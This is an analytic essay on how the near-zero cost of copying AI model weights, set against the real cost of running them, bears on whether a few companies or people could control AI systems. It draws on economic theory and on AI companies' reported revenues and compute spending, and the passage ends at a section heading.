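# How the near-zero cost of copying digital goods affects who controls AI systems

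## Digital goods, AI models and the argument about control

A digital good is a product made of information, such as a song file, a film or a computer program. The first copy can be expensive to produce, but each later copy costs almost nothing. A trained AI model is also a digital good, because it is a file that whoever holds it can copy and send anywhere. This has led some economists and AI researchers to worry that a few companies, or a few people inside them, could end up controlling systems that much of the world relies on. But a file that is cheap to copy is also hard to keep to oneself, which is a reason to expect control to be spread more widely instead.

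### Fixed costs, marginal costs and the two properties of a good

A fixed cost does not change with the number of users. The marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit or serving one more user. For a bakery, the oven is a fixed cost and the flour in the next loaf is part of the marginal cost. If F is the fixed cost, c the marginal cost and n the number of users, then the average cost per user is F/n + c. If a product costs $100 million to develop and one cent per user to supply, the average cost per user is about $100,000 with a thousand users and $1.01 with a hundred million.

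Romer (1990) built a theory of economic growth on this cost structure in *Endogenous Technological Change*. He treated technology as a set of instructions for combining raw materials, and observed that once someone has paid to create the instructions, people can use them repeatedly at no additional cost. His example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a computer disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers to make it. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the same design.

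The design differs from the factory because it is non-rival: one person can use it without leaving less of it for others. Factories and human skills are rival. Romer contrasts a design with the ability to add, since a person who can add cannot be in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. He conceded that non-rivalry is an idealisation, because every design has to be stored on something physical, such as paper or a disk. His argument required only that copying a design cost very little compared with creating it, and the same simplification is good enough for AI models.

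The other property is excludability, the owner's ability to keep others from using a good. In Romer's account, rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability depends on both technology and the legal system. The code of a computer program becomes excludable when a law forbids copying it or the seller encrypts it. A good can therefore lose its excludability suddenly, without itself changing, if someone breaks the encryption or a court rules that copying is allowed.

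The two properties give a grid with four cells:

| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | A loaf of bread | A space in a shopping-centre car park |
| **Non-rival** | A subscription film; a hosted AI model | A public broadcast |

A loaf of bread is excludable because the baker can refuse to hand it over, and rival because once somebody eats it, it is gone. Romer's example of a rival good that is in practice open to all is a parking space, because policing it would cost more than the space is worth. A public broadcast is neither rival nor excludable, since anyone with a receiver can watch it and one more viewer takes nothing from the rest. A subscription film is also non-rival, but the seller restricts access with accounts and encryption. If somebody removes the encryption and posts the file, the film becomes non-excludable in practice and moves one cell to the right in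 the table.

A hosted model, which users reach over the internet while the file stays on the provider's machines, belongs in the same category as the film. The match is slightly inexact because the model is non-rival but the chips that run it are rival. A chip can work on many users' questions at once, but only up to a limit, and capacity that one user takes up is unavailable to others.

In *Digital Economics*, a review of research on digital markets, Goldfarb and Tucker (2017) emphasize non-rivalry rather than low marginal cost itself. They point out that simple economic models with a marginal cost of zero look much like models with a positive one. The larger difference is who can make copies. Anyone can reproduce a digital good at near-zero cost and without loss of quality, unless someone deliberately uses legal or technical means to prevent it. A customer who buys an unprotected file can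 therefore supply the whole market, whereas buying a loaf of bread doesn't enable a customer to bake more.

Owners sometimes choose not to exclude people from using their digital goods. Goldfarb and Tucker's main examples are Wikipedia and open-source software, whose code anyone may use and alter. One explanation they report for open-source software is that programmers give away code to show employers their skill, and companies do so because they sell something that goes with it, such as hardware or consulting.

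Most producers of digital goods want to restrict access to them because copying is so cheap. Competition tends to push the price of a good down to its marginal cost, which for information is close to zero, leaving nothing to cover the fixed cost of producing it. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) conclude that anyone who invests in new information has to limit its spread to earn a return. Societies have helped them do this through intellectual property law and by tolerating monopolies, or have paid for the information with public funds. Vincent, Prewitt and Li argue that the gains then go disproportionately to whoever controls the channels through which information passes. Their paper advocates mainly for journalists, researchers and artists whose work goes into AI systems, but the pricing problem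 it rests on is old and well established, and AI developers face it too.

### What an AI model is

The models discussed here are general-purpose ones, which can write text, produce code, make images or carry out tasks on a computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes how developers make them. A model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the model is made up of these weights and a little code.

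Training sets the weights. The developer feeds the network an enormous number of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The longest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The chips and the time on them are called compute. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the developer must spend nearly all of that before the system has its first customer.

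Inference is the use of a model after it has been trained. When someone asks for a travel itinerary, for example, a computer runs the request through the model's weights to produce one. Each request needs compute, so running a model costs money even when copying it costs almost nothing.

A model is also only part of the product people use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Some systems include filters that block certain requests or answers. Someone who wants to change how the product behaves can therefore retrain the model or change only the components around it.

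Developers differ in how much access they give outsiders to their models. A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, which receive the user's request and send back only the answer. Some providers offer only an app. Others let outside companies send requests from their own software, so a shop's customer-service assistant may be another firm's model. A few also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on the customer's own data. The customer doesn't receive the weights in any of these arrangements.

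An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 are examples. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source", since the developer often withholds the training data and code and may attach licence conditions. But people who have the weights can run the model on their own machines, study it, modify it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. In the grid above, publishing the weights moves a model from the cell with the subscription film to the one with the public broadcast.

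Bengio and colleagues note that the host of a model can roll out a fix to all users at once after launch, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot be sure that anyone will install the new version.

### Market share, control and political power

Discussions of AI and concentration often move between costs, market concentration and control over decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 survey, describes high development costs and small costs per query, infers a tendency towards market concentration, and concludes that "a few companies will likely dominate decision-making" about general-purpose AI. That conclusion may well be right, but it is about decisions rather than sales, so establishing it takes more than a market statistic.

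Market share is the fraction of sales or use that goes to one supplier. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) estimated it from visits to chatbot websites. A foundation model is a large model that others can adapt to many uses. Control is the ability to decide how a system behaves and who may use it. Political power is the ability to decide what other people must or may do, whether through law, force or their dependence on something one can withhold.

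A company's share of AI use doesn't always match its control over AI systems. If most of the world ran one open-weight model, its developer would have very little control, because each user could alter a private copy or ignore the next release. A small firm that hosted the only model used by a country's tax office would have complete control over that important system, despite its tiny market share.

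Control also depends on a company's internal arrangements, which sales figures don't measure. One host might let a single engineer change the model that customers use, while another of equal size requires approval from six people in different departments. The two hosts differ in how many key-holders must agree, where a key-holder is a person whose credentials or approval are needed to copy, change or switch off a system. "Concentration of control" here means that few people can decide how widely used systems behave and who may use them.

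Control of a system is also different from political power. The owner of a popular chess program decides what millions of players see but gains very little political power from it. A government with no direct access to a model may still be able to order its host to change it.

### The argument in five premises

With these distinctions in place, the worry about cheap copying can take the form of an argument:

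1. Whoever holds a trained model can copy it and use it at almost no extra cost.
2. So one or a few suppliers can serve the world.
3. Owners can keep others from copying the model.
4. Whoever can change the central copy changes it for every user.
5. Control of such systems gives power over people.

The conclusion is that a small group could hold that power.

Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) supports the first premise in *AI and the Economy*, writing that a trained model can often serve millions of users at minimal additional cost. However, the premise conflates copying the model file with using the model, and using it is more expensive.

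Vipra and Korinek then turn to the second premise. They find that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the market more cheaply than two or more could, and they add that several firms training large models for the same tasks duplicate costs unnecessarily. The premise only concerns what suppliers can do, so it does not show that one firm will serve everybody. Vipra and Korinek also expect quite intense competition among models a step behind the best. It matters, too, how many suppliers "few" means, because five hosts with separate sets of key-holders would be much less alarming than one, even if an economist would call both markets concentrated.

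Owners' ability to keep others from copying a model depends on security, law and their own decisions, and the first two premises do not guarantee it. If owners do not prevent copying, many people hold the model and no small group controls it.

The fourth premise is true of hosted models but not of open-weight ones. Even for hosted models, "central copy" is a simplification, because the host runs duplicates on many machines and replaces them all when it issues a new version. The copy is central in the sense that one organisation decides what every duplicate contains.

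Whether the fifth premise is true depends less on economics or engineering than on what people use the systems for, how easily they could switch to another, and what courts, legislatures and armies do in the meantime. The 2025 safety report raises the possibility that a few companies or governments could use general-purpose AI for manipulation, censorship and control, but the possibility of such use doesn't show that they would have power over a population. Someone could accept the first four premises and still think they describe only a large, well-run software company.

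### Which premises cheap copying supports

Cheap copying supports the first premise almost by definition. It supports the second because a supplier can then spread the cost of training over any number of users. It also helps support the fourth, because sending out a changed version means copying it, and a host could hardly change a system for everyone at once if each copy were expensive to replace.

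The near-zero cost of copying threatens the third premise. It lets an owner serve everyone, but it also lets a copy escape, and one escaped copy is enough to make more. Goldfarb and Tucker quote an older description of the internet as a "giant, out of control copying machine". The argument about control requires an owner who can make as many copies as it wants inside its own data centres and prevent any from leaving. If a copy does leave, two other premises also weaken. People with the weights and enough compute can become suppliers themselves, which weakens the second, and the owner's later changes never reach their copies, which weakens the fourth.

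A model can leave its owner's control if someone steals it or the owner publishes it. Distillation, which means training another model on its outputs, can also partly reproduce it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Owners often publish models, however, and some of the published models are very good.

A single release is enough to end an owner's exclusive control of a model, but the owner can go on to train a better one. How much control the owner keeps after a release therefore depends on the gap between the best hosted models and the best models anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues put this gap at less than a year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for AI safety, puts it at only several months. If last year's model is good enough for the work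 people want done, a lead of that size gives the owner little control over them. But if they need the newest model because their competitors or adversaries have it, a few months of exclusive possession may be enough control for the argument to hold.

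## Why cheap copying favours a few large suppliers

The idea that a few suppliers could serve the whole world rests on how average cost falls as a seller gains users. With q users, a fixed cost F and a marginal cost of c per user a year, total cost is C(q) = F + cq and average cost is

AC = F/q + c

If F is $1 billion, c is $1 per user a year and the seller has to earn back the whole of F in one year, the average cost falls steeply at first and then levels off:

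| Users | Fixed cost per user | Average cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $100 | $101 |
| 100 million | $10 | $11 |
| 1 billion | $1 | $2 |
| 2 billion | $0.50 | $1.50 |

A seller with 10 million users cannot match the prices of one with a billion. But the seller with a billion users saves only 50 cents per user by doubling in size, and its average cost can never fall below c. The advantage of size therefore depends heavily on c. If each user cost $50 a year to serve instead of $1, the seller with a billion users would have an average cost of $51 and a rival a tenth its size would have one of $60, so the rival would be at a disadvantage but could still compete.

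### Natural monopoly and the price war

The formal test for a natural monopoly is whether costs are subadditive, meaning that for any two quantities q1 and q2

C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2)

With the costs above, the left side is F + c(q1 + q2) and the right side is 2F + c(q1 + q2), so a single firm always saves F. One firm serving a billion users spends $2 billion in the year. Two firms that split those users equally spend $1.5 billion each, for a total of $3 billion, because each has paid to develop its own product.

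This condition concerns only costs. Whether two firms can both survive depends on how hard they compete on price. Each has an average cost of $3, so both could make a comfortable profit if customers were willing to pay $10 a year and neither firm undercut the other.

Suppose two firms each spend $1 billion developing identical products that cost $1 per user to serve, and they split a billion users evenly. If both charge $3, both break even. If one firm cuts its price to $2.90, all billion users move to it, and it takes in $2.9 billion against costs of $2 billion. The other firm cannot recover the $1 billion it has already spent, so it is better off serving customers at any price above $1 than having none, and it cuts its price too. The cuts end at $1, the marginal cost, where each firm covers the cost of serving its users but loses its $1 billion development cost. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*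 (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes the same problem with two factories that make ping-pong balls. A firm that expects this outcome will not develop the second product. Fierce price competition between identical goods can therefore leave a market with one supplier and no rival to undercut it.

Prices in online markets seldom fall that far. Goldfarb and Tucker report a comparison of 20 books and 20 CDs at twelve retailers that sold online, offline or both. Online prices were substantially lower, but retailers still charged different prices for the same title, partly because they differed in reputation, delivery and service. Sellers can also make prices harder to compare. Some memory chip retailers attracted customers with a low price on a comparison site, then showed them more expensive products. Each additional printed book or memory chip costs money to make, though, so this evidence is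 more about how easily shoppers compare prices than about free copying.

### Versions, bundles and differentiation

Copying an information good costs next to nothing, so it makes little sense for the producer to set the price by adding a margin to that cost. Varian (1997), in *Versioning Information Goods*, argues that the price should depend on what the good is worth to the buyer. Buyers can value the same information very differently, and one way to charge them different prices is versioning, which means selling versions of different quality and letting customers choose.

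Shapiro and Varian (1998) give the example of a newsletter that 100 people would pay $20 to read and 1,000 people would pay $6 to read. Sending out another copy costs nothing. The most profitable single price is $6, which brings in $6,600. But any of these readers would pay $5 to get it two days late, so the publisher can charge $20 on Wednesday and $5 on Friday, and earn $2,000 plus $5,000. If each issue cost $6,800 to write, the publisher would cover that cost only by selling both versions.

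A cheaper version also limits what the seller can charge for the expensive one. In another example from Shapiro and Varian, 40 impatient customers would pay $100 for information immediately and $40 for it with a delay, while 60 patient customers would pay $50 and $30. If the delayed version costs $30, buying it leaves an impatient customer $10 better off, so the seller can charge at most $90 for the immediate version. Revenue is then $5,400, compared with $5,000 from selling the immediate version to everybody at $50. Selling both versions brings in more because the delay removes 60% of the value for impatient customers but only 40% for patient ones. Bhargava and Choudhary (2008), in *When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?*, identify the general requirement that the customers who value the best version most must lose proportionally more from the inferior one.

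Versioning helps a seller that already has some protection from competitors to recover its fixed cost. It does not provide that protection itself, since a rival with an identical product could offer the same two versions for less. Sellers also seem to use versioning less than theory suggests. Goldfarb and Tucker found little evidence of sophisticated price discrimination online and noted how uniform digital music prices were.

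Bundling, the sale of several products for one price, can both raise revenue and deter rivals. Varian (2001), in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, imagines a software company with two customers. Mark would pay $120 for a word processor and $100 for a spreadsheet, and Noah would pay the reverse. If the company sells the programs separately at $100 each, it earns $400. If it sells them as a pair for $220, it earns $440, because each customer would pay $220 for the two programs together.

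Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1999), in *Bundling Information Goods*, extend the idea to bundles of hundreds or thousands of goods. Someone who doesn't care for one item will probably like another, so by the law of large numbers, customers' average valuations per item are similar for a big bundle. Suppose customers' valuations of each item are spread evenly from zero to $1, and each customer's valuation of one item is independent of their valuations of the others. A seller of single items does best by charging 50 cents, which half the customers will pay, earning an average of 25 cents per item from each potential customer. Nearly everyone values a very large bundle at about 50 cents per item, so the seller can almost double its revenue by charging slightly less than that and selling to nearly everyone.

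All this requires copies to be almost free, because the bundler supplies each customer with many items they will never use. In the same example, bundling two goods stops being worthwhile when a copy costs about 14 cents, and bundling a very large number does so at about 41 cents. The limit is far lower for specialised goods. If 99% of customers have no use for any given item, the large bundle becomes unprofitable at a cost of less than half a cent per copy.

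Bakos and Brynjolfsson's *Bundling and Competition on the Internet* (1999) examines how bundling affects competitors. A newcomer with a better or cheaper product may stay out of the market because the bundler's customers already have something similar at no extra charge. A bundler can also enter another supplier's market by adding one item to its bundle, and may drive that supplier out. Large bundlers can also outbid small ones for new content. The paper shows that these advantages arise even without economies of scale or network effects, so bundling could concentrate a market even if every product in it were cheap to develop. Varian illustrates the difficulty for newcomers with the software company Sun, which competed with Microsoft's bundle of office programs by offering its own bundle for free.

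Sellers can also avoid the price war by making their products different from their rivals'. If two news sites appeal to different tastes, a small price cut by one will not win over the other's readers, so both can charge more than the marginal cost. Such differentiation can support many suppliers. A supplier can also differentiate itself by what it knows. Varian describes AmeriServe, which sold paper supplies to fast-food restaurants and could use its order records to forecast their needs better than the restaurants could.

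### Superstars

When customers agree on which product is better, differentiation has the opposite effect and moves the market towards a single seller. The economist Sherwin Rosen developed this idea in 1981 to explain the earnings of top performers. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*, he observed that they earn far more than second-rank performers, although most of the audience would struggle to hear much difference.

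Cheap copying lets a small advantage in quality produce a large difference in income. Suppose every listener values one recording at $10 and another at $9.50, and copies cost nothing. Even if the owner of the weaker recording cuts its price to zero, the owner of the better one can charge 49 cents and still win every listener. With 100 million listeners, a quality advantage of about 5% earns the better recording's owner $49 million, while the other owner earns nothing. In a concert hall, the better performer would run out of seats, and the remaining listeners would have to settle for the second-best.

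Rosen's theory doesn't need a large fixed cost, so it applies even if both recordings cost almost nothing to make. The market goes to the best supplier, which may not be the biggest, so a newcomer with a slightly better recording could take it over at once. A newcomer competing against a supplier with a cost advantage would first have to find a great many customers. The theory also assumes that listeners largely agree about quality. If half of them prefer jazz, even the best opera singer won't win them over by charging less.

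### Network effects

A product has network effects if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguishes several sources of these effects. A telephone is more useful when there are more people to call. A popular computer attracts more software, and a popular make of car has more garages that can repair it.

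In Katz and Shapiro's model, a customer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product, where r is the product's value to the customer on its own and v(y) is the value added by a network the customer expects to have y members. The model sets the cost of production to zero, so any concentration comes from demand alone. If everyone expects one firm to dominate, its product is worth more to them than an otherwise identical one, so they pay more for it and join its network, and the expectation comes true. Economists call this slide towards a single network tipping. With different expectations, the same customers could have settled on another firm or split among several.

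This result depends on the products being incompatible. If users of one network can reach users of all the others, they have no reason to prefer the biggest. Katz and Shapiro find that with full compatibility the only possible outcome is that all firms have equal shares, and that adding firms brings the price closer to marginal cost. They also find that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society overall, while small firms tend to favour it. Varian gives the example of the Bell System, which in the 1890s refused to let competing telephone companies use its new long-distance service.

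A larger firm spends less per user, and network effects, which Varian calls "demand-side economies of scale", can also let it charge more per user. Software often has both advantages, and each new customer then strengthens both. A regulator could remove the advantage of a large network by forcing its owner to connect with rivals, but this would not lower a small rival's average cost.

### Spending that grows with the market

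So far F has been a fixed number, and if it stays fixed, a growing market should make room for more firms. In a standard model, N identical firms each decide how much to sell, and customers spend a total of S on whatever is on offer. Each firm then earns S/N² before paying its fixed cost. New firms enter until this equals F, which gives

N = √(S/F)

If F is $1 billion and customers spend $25 billion, the market supports five firms. If spending grows to $100 billion, it supports ten.

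*Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton, 1991) points out that firms may raise F as the market grows. A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover by leaving the market. Some sunk costs are more or less given, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. Others are endogenous, meaning that firms choose how much to spend, as with advertising and research. If customers respond strongly to quality, a larger market makes it worthwhile to spend more on quality, and firms that don't keep up lose their customers. In the example, if firms respond to the fourfold growth in customer spending by raising F to $4 billion, S/F returns to 25 and the market again has room for only five firms.

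Cheap copying increases this incentive, because a firm pays for an improvement once and can then give it to every user. Suppose an improvement costs $1 billion to develop and makes a product worth $2 more a year to each user. A firm with 100 million users could collect at most $200 million a year for it and might well decide not to develop it, but a firm with a billion users could collect up to $2 billion a year. Sutton's theory therefore gives reason to doubt that market growth will reduce concentration. It also explains why a market might keep several large suppliers but never have hundreds.

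Most of the tests come from outside the digital economy. Sutton compared twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Román (2010) studied shops in Chile in *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry*. He found that in trades where endogenous spending was unlikely, larger markets were less concentrated. Among supermarkets, which he presumed to advertise more heavily, concentration did not change with market size.

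Sunk costs can also keep firms in a market. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* examined 31 chemical products and found that, after controlling for market size and the cost of entry, products with higher sunk costs relative to variable costs had more producers. A producer that cannot resell its plant has little reason to leave as long as the price covers its running costs, like the losing firm in the price war. This is evidence against the view that sunk costs always deter entry, but not against Sutton's account of competition over quality, because the chemicals were standard products.

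### Reasons to expect more suppliers, or weaker ones

Some economists think a market with a single supplier can behave much like a competitive one. William Baumol and others, who developed the theory of contestable markets in the early 1980s, argued that the threat of entry restrains a monopolist, provided that an entrant can leave again without losing its investment. If the firm with a billion users and an average cost of $2 charged $5, an entrant could sell to everybody at $4, make a large profit and leave when the first firm cut its price. To prevent this, the first firm has to charge about $2 from the beginning.

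A market is contestable only if firms can leave it without losing much of what they spent to enter. Kessides and Tang, in *Sunk Costs, Market Contestability, and the Size Distribution of Firms*, treat low sunk costs as the sign of a contestable market and find, as the theory predicts, that firms in such markets are closer to one another in size. But a company that has spent $1 billion writing a program can rarely sell it for anything like that amount if it is unfinished or unpopular. The theory therefore probably applies better to airline routes, where the aircraft can be moved to another route, than to most digital goods.

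A supplier is also weaker if its customers can leave easily. Changing to other software may mean converting files and retraining staff, and Varian reports one study in which installing a large business system cost eleven times as much as the software. Economists call it lock-in when such costs make changing supplier nearly unthinkable. Where switching is easy, even a large network can lose its users quickly. Goldstein and Salib give the example of MySpace, whose users left after Facebook arrived.

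Varian gives several further reasons why the textbook analysis of natural monopoly may not apply to technology companies. Firms that expect the biggest to win will cut their prices to become the biggest. Fast growth also gives challengers a chance. A market growing by 40% a year doubles in about two years, so even if the leader has signed up every current customer, half the customers two years later may be new. VisiCalc and Lotus each dominated spreadsheets and later lost that position. New technology can also lower fixed costs. Desktop publishing allowed many new magazines to start, although larger companies later bought a good number of them.

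Most of Varian's reasons concern the prices customers pay, and they are less reassuring about the number of suppliers. Three dominant spreadsheets in succession may keep prices down, but at any given time one company still decides what most spreadsheet users get.

The writer Jeremy Rifkin drew a much more radical conclusion in *The Zero Marginal Cost Society* (2014). As in the price war, competition pushes prices towards marginal cost, and technology pushes marginal cost towards zero. He expects this to gradually erode profits across much of the economy, beyond information goods, as cheap renewable energy and 3D printing spread. He thinks production will then move from companies to what he calls the Collaborative Commons, networks of people who make things for themselves and share them.

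In standard theory, such competition would eliminate profits, as Rifkin argues, but firms would then either stop investing or find a way to restrict copying. Rifkin's outcome requires either that the fixed cost fall as well or that enough people pay it without expecting a profit. Open-source software meets the second condition in part. Goldfarb and Tucker cite an estimate that one open-source program, Apache, which runs websites, has provided the US economy with at least $2 billion in benefits that official statistics miss.

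Recorded music is a good test of the first requirement, because free copying arrived there suddenly. Most of the studies that Goldfarb and Tucker review find that free copying reduced revenue. Yet the economist Joel Waldfogel found that the quality of new music stopped declining after free copying took off in 1999. He measured quality from lists of the best albums and from how long people went on using the music. He explains the result by the fact that making and distributing a record had also become much cheaper. Producers whose first copy still costs a billion dollars have no such savings to offset lost revenue.

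### What happened in digital markets

In 2001 Varian expected most of these forces to make technology-intensive industries more concentrated. The evidence Goldfarb and Tucker had collected by 2017 is more mixed. Much of it concerns how easily people can find products online, which changed at the same time as the cost of copying.

Some studies found a "long tail", in which sales spread out over a larger number of obscure products. One retailer, for example, sold a wider variety of goods through its website than through its traditional sales channel. Other studies found superstar effects. The early internet, for instance, led to a relative increase in the number of large bookshops and travel agencies. The two findings are compatible, because both the most popular products and the niche ones can gain at the expense of those in the middle. Website design also affects the balance. A recommendation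 system that lists what most buyers chose directs still more customers to bestsellers, while one that looks for items bought unusually often by similar customers can help obscure products.

Online information has sometimes helped small firms compete with large ones. After the review site Yelp spread, chain restaurants lost ground to independent ones, presumably because diners no longer needed a familiar brand to judge the quality of a meal. A study of hotels had a similar result. But restaurants and hotels sell something that nobody can copy for free. Yelp's product is information, and the same reviews can guide any number of diners.

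Long-tail studies also need careful reading because they usually count products, not companies. The retailer that sold a wider variety online was still one retailer. Millions of songs can find listeners through a handful of streaming services, and Goldfarb and Tucker note that most major technology firms run similar platforms, which connect customers with other people's products. A market can therefore offer more choice while fewer companies decide what is sold there and on what terms.

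When one company dominates a market, its market share doesn't show which of the theories explains why. *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* proposes a way to isolate the role of network effects, by comparing a market's expected concentration with the concentration expected without them. Nobody can observe the second figure, so researchers have to calculate it from a model of how customers and firms would have behaved, and its accuracy depends on the model's.

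## The cost of copying a model and the cost of running it

Every answer from a trained model takes chips and electricity, and the leading developers spend billions of dollars a year on them. Yet the first premise of the argument about control is that a trained model is about as cheap to use as the products in the last section's examples. Those products cost only $1 a year per user to serve, which gave a large seller an overwhelming advantage.

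### Copying the file

A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A line that carries 10 gigabits a second can transfer it in about 27 minutes. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors. Nearly all of a model's parameters are weights, so at two bytes each Kimi K3 would take about 75 minutes to transfer over the same line.

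The time it takes to copy a model depends only on the size of its file, so a model that cost a billion dollars to train takes no longer to copy than a much cheaper one of the same size. But running the copy requires loading it onto suitable chips.

### Why every answer needs compute

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It writes one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Producing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for every weight, so a model with a trillion weights needs about 2 trillion operations per token.

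The weights also have to reach the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. That part has room for only a few of them, so fast memory beside the chip holds the rest. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1.128 terabytes of this memory, according to an article on longform.social. A 2-terabyte model therefore needs two such servers, or 16 chips.

Suppose each chip can read 5 terabytes a second from its memory and perform a quadrillion operations a second, roughly the H200's specifications. Together, the 16 chips need 25 milliseconds to read all the weights for each token, so they can write at most 40 tokens a second for a single user. The arithmetic for each token takes about an eighth of a millisecond, so the processors are idle almost all the time while the weights are read from memory.

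A host can fill that time by serving other people. Once a weight has reached the processor, the chip can apply it to many users' tokens before fetching the next one. Engineers call this batching. If the host pays $3 an hour for each chip, or $48 an hour in total, batching has the following effect on its costs:

| Users served at once | Tokens per second, all users | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
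| 1 | 40 | $333 |
| 10 | 400 | $33 |
| 100 | 4,000 | $3.33 |
| 200 | 8,000 | $1.67 |
| 400 | 8,000 | $1.67 |

With 200 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. If the host adds another 200, the chips produce no more tokens in total, so everyone's answers arrive at half the speed. To restore the speed, the host has to rent another 16 chips. An extra user therefore costs the host nothing while the batch has room, but the first one who doesn't fit costs $48 an hour. For a service with millions of users, these jumps in cost even out, and the cost per token is roughly constant.

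Memory can run out before the processors are fully busy. The 16 chips hold about 2.26 terabytes, of which the model leaves about 256 gigabytes free. The chips use that space to store intermediate results for each conversation, so they don't have to recalculate them for every new token. With 200 users, each conversation gets about 1.3 gigabytes. A user who uploads several long documents may need far more, which leaves room for fewer users and makes every token more expensive.

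Some models reduce the arithmetic by using only a fraction of their weights for each token, but the whole model still has to be in memory because the next token may need a different fraction. Chips can process a user's question faster than they can generate the answer because they can process all the question's tokens together. Anthropic accordingly charges less for input than for output. Sacra lists Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

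Electricity is a small part of the bill. If each chip and the equipment around it draw one kilowatt, and power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the 16 chips costs $1.60 an hour. Most of the remaining $46.40 pays for the hardware.

In this example, someone who runs a private copy for one conversation at a time pays 200 times as much per token as a busy host. Batching therefore gives hosts a large advantage over individuals, but it gives the largest hosts much less of an advantage over medium-sized ones, because a few hundred simultaneous users are enough to lower the cost to $1.67. Real services often spread a model over many more chips and need more users to keep them busy, but still far fewer than a billion.

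### The companies' accounts

Anthropic published its compute costs in October 2026 in its S-1, the prospectus that a US company files before selling shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of the year. An amended filing in November added the third quarter, for which Sacra gives the figures:

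| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.163 billion | $2.334 billion | $2.01 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | $8.945 billion | $0.55 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.956 billion | $9.863 billion | $0.58 |

The compute figures include training as well as inference, so they set an upper limit on the cost of inference but don't measure marginal cost. In the first half of 2026, inference cost Anthropic at most 55 cents per dollar of revenue on average, and probably a good deal less.

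Anthropic's compute spending rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue between the second and third quarters. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute on multi-year contracts. Some of that compute may have gone to training. Even so, a sudden rise in demand can force an AI company to pay extra for chips it hasn't reserved, which never happens to a seller of digital songs.

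*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI earned about $6 billion in revenue across all its products and spent about $4 billion on inference between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 in December. That gives a gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of supplying the product, of about 30%, with a plausible range of 25% to 45%. The paper gives 60% to 80% as typical for software companies. Its estimates rest on press reports and on the assumption that OpenAI's inference spending over the year rose in step with its revenue.

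Much of the gap in gross margin between OpenAI and ordinary software companies comes from the cost of serving users who pay nothing. A software company can give its product to millions of people for almost nothing, but OpenAI has to pay for the computation behind every free answer. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, of which about $4.5 billion was for paying users. Its revenue that year was about $13.1 billion. If inference for paying users had been its only cost, its gross margin would have been about 66%, well within the normal range for software.

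Margins seem to have improved since then. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), a Chinese news report on figures OpenAI gave its shareholders, puts first-quarter 2026 revenue at $5.7 billion and the cost of that revenue, mainly inference, at $3.5 billion. That is a gross margin of 39%, up from 33% a year earlier. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, has much higher estimates for Anthropic, according to the trade magazine R&D World. In May 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's margin on inference had risen from 38% to more than 70%, and it later put the margin on one model, Opus 4.8, above 85%.

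If the estimates for Anthropic are right, running its models takes up as small a share of revenue as supplying ordinary software does. But a high margin doesn't mean that running a model costs almost nothing, because the margin also depends on the price. A company that charges $20 for an answer that costs $3 to produce has a gross margin of 85%.

OpenAI's losses are not evidence that it loses money on each answer. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but that loss includes research and training. In the first quarter, research and development alone cost $8.6 billion, about two and a half times as much as supplying the service. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports total spending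 for 2025 from audited accounts, and Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of that year's inference bill is about a quarter of it.

### The example with a higher cost per user
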